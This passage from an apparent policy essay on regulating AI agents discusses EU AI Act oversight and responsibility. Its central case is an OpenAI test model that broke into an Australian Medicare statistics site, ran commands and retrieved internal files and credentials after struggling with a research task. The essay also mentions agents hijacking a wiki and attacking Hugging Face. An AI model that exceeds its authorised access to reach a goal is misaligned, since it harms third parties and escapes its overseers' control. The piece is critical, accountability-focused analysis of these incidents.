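Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. They trace much of the difficulty to assumptions lawmakers made before agents were common: that a system has a clear boundary when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role.

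Classification depends partly on the provider's intended use for the system, but the same agent could sort both holiday photographs and job applications. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would close part of this gap. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of this material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

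The company that trained the model understands it best, but cannot foresee everything that will happen when someone connects it to particular tools and records. The deployer knows its own office but may know little about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues call this split in knowledge a problem of "many hands", and doubt that requiring providers to disclose information will solve it. They add that American software companies have sometimes passed risk management to their customers, who had less practical control over the risk.

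The 2026 amendment deals with part of the problem. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes its provider under the Act. The original provider must then supply technical documents, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system this way. A customer who ignores that warning may have the legal duties of a provider without the information needed to carry them out.

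Even a well-informed supervisor may not know what counts as a mistake. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. They use it to criticise the Act's accuracy requirement, since no single allocation is clearly correct. For the same reason, a supervisor can't reliably correct the agent's decisions until someone with the authority to do so has decided how to weigh these aims.

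Some failures also develop over many actions, as when the researcher's agent turned away mostly students. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, with a second AI agent as its "CEO". Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These losses were trivial and a vending machine is not high-risk, but an agent that handles benefit claims could go wrong gradually too.

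Baum and colleagues are more optimistic about Article 14, because they count setting the agent's limits and inspecting its work afterwards as part of the period of use. Gardhouse and colleagues may still be right that the article was written for a different kind of system. Courts will have few chances to decide this until the duties apply.

### An agent on an Australian government website

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When the model had difficulty finding the answer, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files.

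OpenAI had trained the model, set the task and run the test, so this case did not involve many hands. Services Australia, the agency that operates the website, was neither a user nor a supervisor and did not know that the test was taking place. Emails and text messages that the government released in November show who learned of the incident and when. This timeline, in Australian Eastern time, is mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

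| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent enters the website between about 4 and 5 a.m. |
| **12 August** | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| **11 September** | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| **15 September** | Staff confirm the weakness, rate the incident "low" in impact and take the website offline |
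| **17 September** | The responsible minister's advisers learn of it |
| **19 September** | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| **24 September** | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June, the date in California at the time. OpenAI told Services Australia 83 days after the break-in, having known about it for at least 29 of those days. It discovered the break-in while reviewing old tests after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

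The email also gave a false assurance. It said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a later statement, listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI has consistently said that it found no evidence of access to individual medical records.

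In its statement *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation in June and that it should have handled its response better. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and that it would now notify people even when it had only partial information. Notifying people early is the right policy, provided the company quickly corrects any mistakes in its early notices. OpenAI took a month to investigate this incident and still sent Services Australia a wrong answer about credentials.

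Kwon also said that staff treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that this monitoring allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. If so, OpenAI could have avoided much of the earlier delay.

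At the time, AI companies could largely decide whether to report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Voluntary disclosure had already failed once that year. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story.

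On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would create a regulator, require companies to report incidents quickly and allow significant penalties. It has not published the full review. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it is unclear whether OpenAI's breach violated any Australian law. Federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

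The review also suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit it by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by a model it was responsible for developing. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions, which would help when no person intended the break-in.

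The offence would be narrower than the answerability Baum and colleagues describe. A company that had taken reasonable steps would not be guilty, but it would still owe Services Australia an explanation. HeadTopics also reports that companies can expect some protection from penalties if they disclose incidents on time. Without that protection, a company that discovered a breach nobody else had noticed would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

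### What each position implies

If people supervise proactive systems as Tennenhouse proposed, those who set the policy should answer for it. At a letting agency, for example, the manager would have to explain why the software assistant could write to guarantors without approval. But someone supervising a thousand agents cannot judge each action. The organisation that assigned so many should therefore take responsibility for mistakes the supervisor had no realistic chance of catching, and keep records good enough to find them.

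Defenders of direct control would make the clerk responsible for each message, since she would see it and choose to send it. This is the clear line of responsibility Shneiderman wanted. Holding her responsible is fair if the screen shows each tenant's name beside the correct account and she has time to compare them. If she has to press "send" 40 times in five minutes, she is much easier to blame than before but has little more control. The developer remains responsible for the screen's accuracy.

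With mixed initiative, responsibility can change from one message to the next. The clerk answers for the messages she approved, and whoever set the threshold for asking answers for those the assistant sent by itself. Responsibility for shared decisions is harder to assign. If the assistant suggested writing to the father and the clerk agreed, the agency needs to know what information the assistant showed her and whether it mentioned any doubt about the name, but the log may show only that she clicked "yes".
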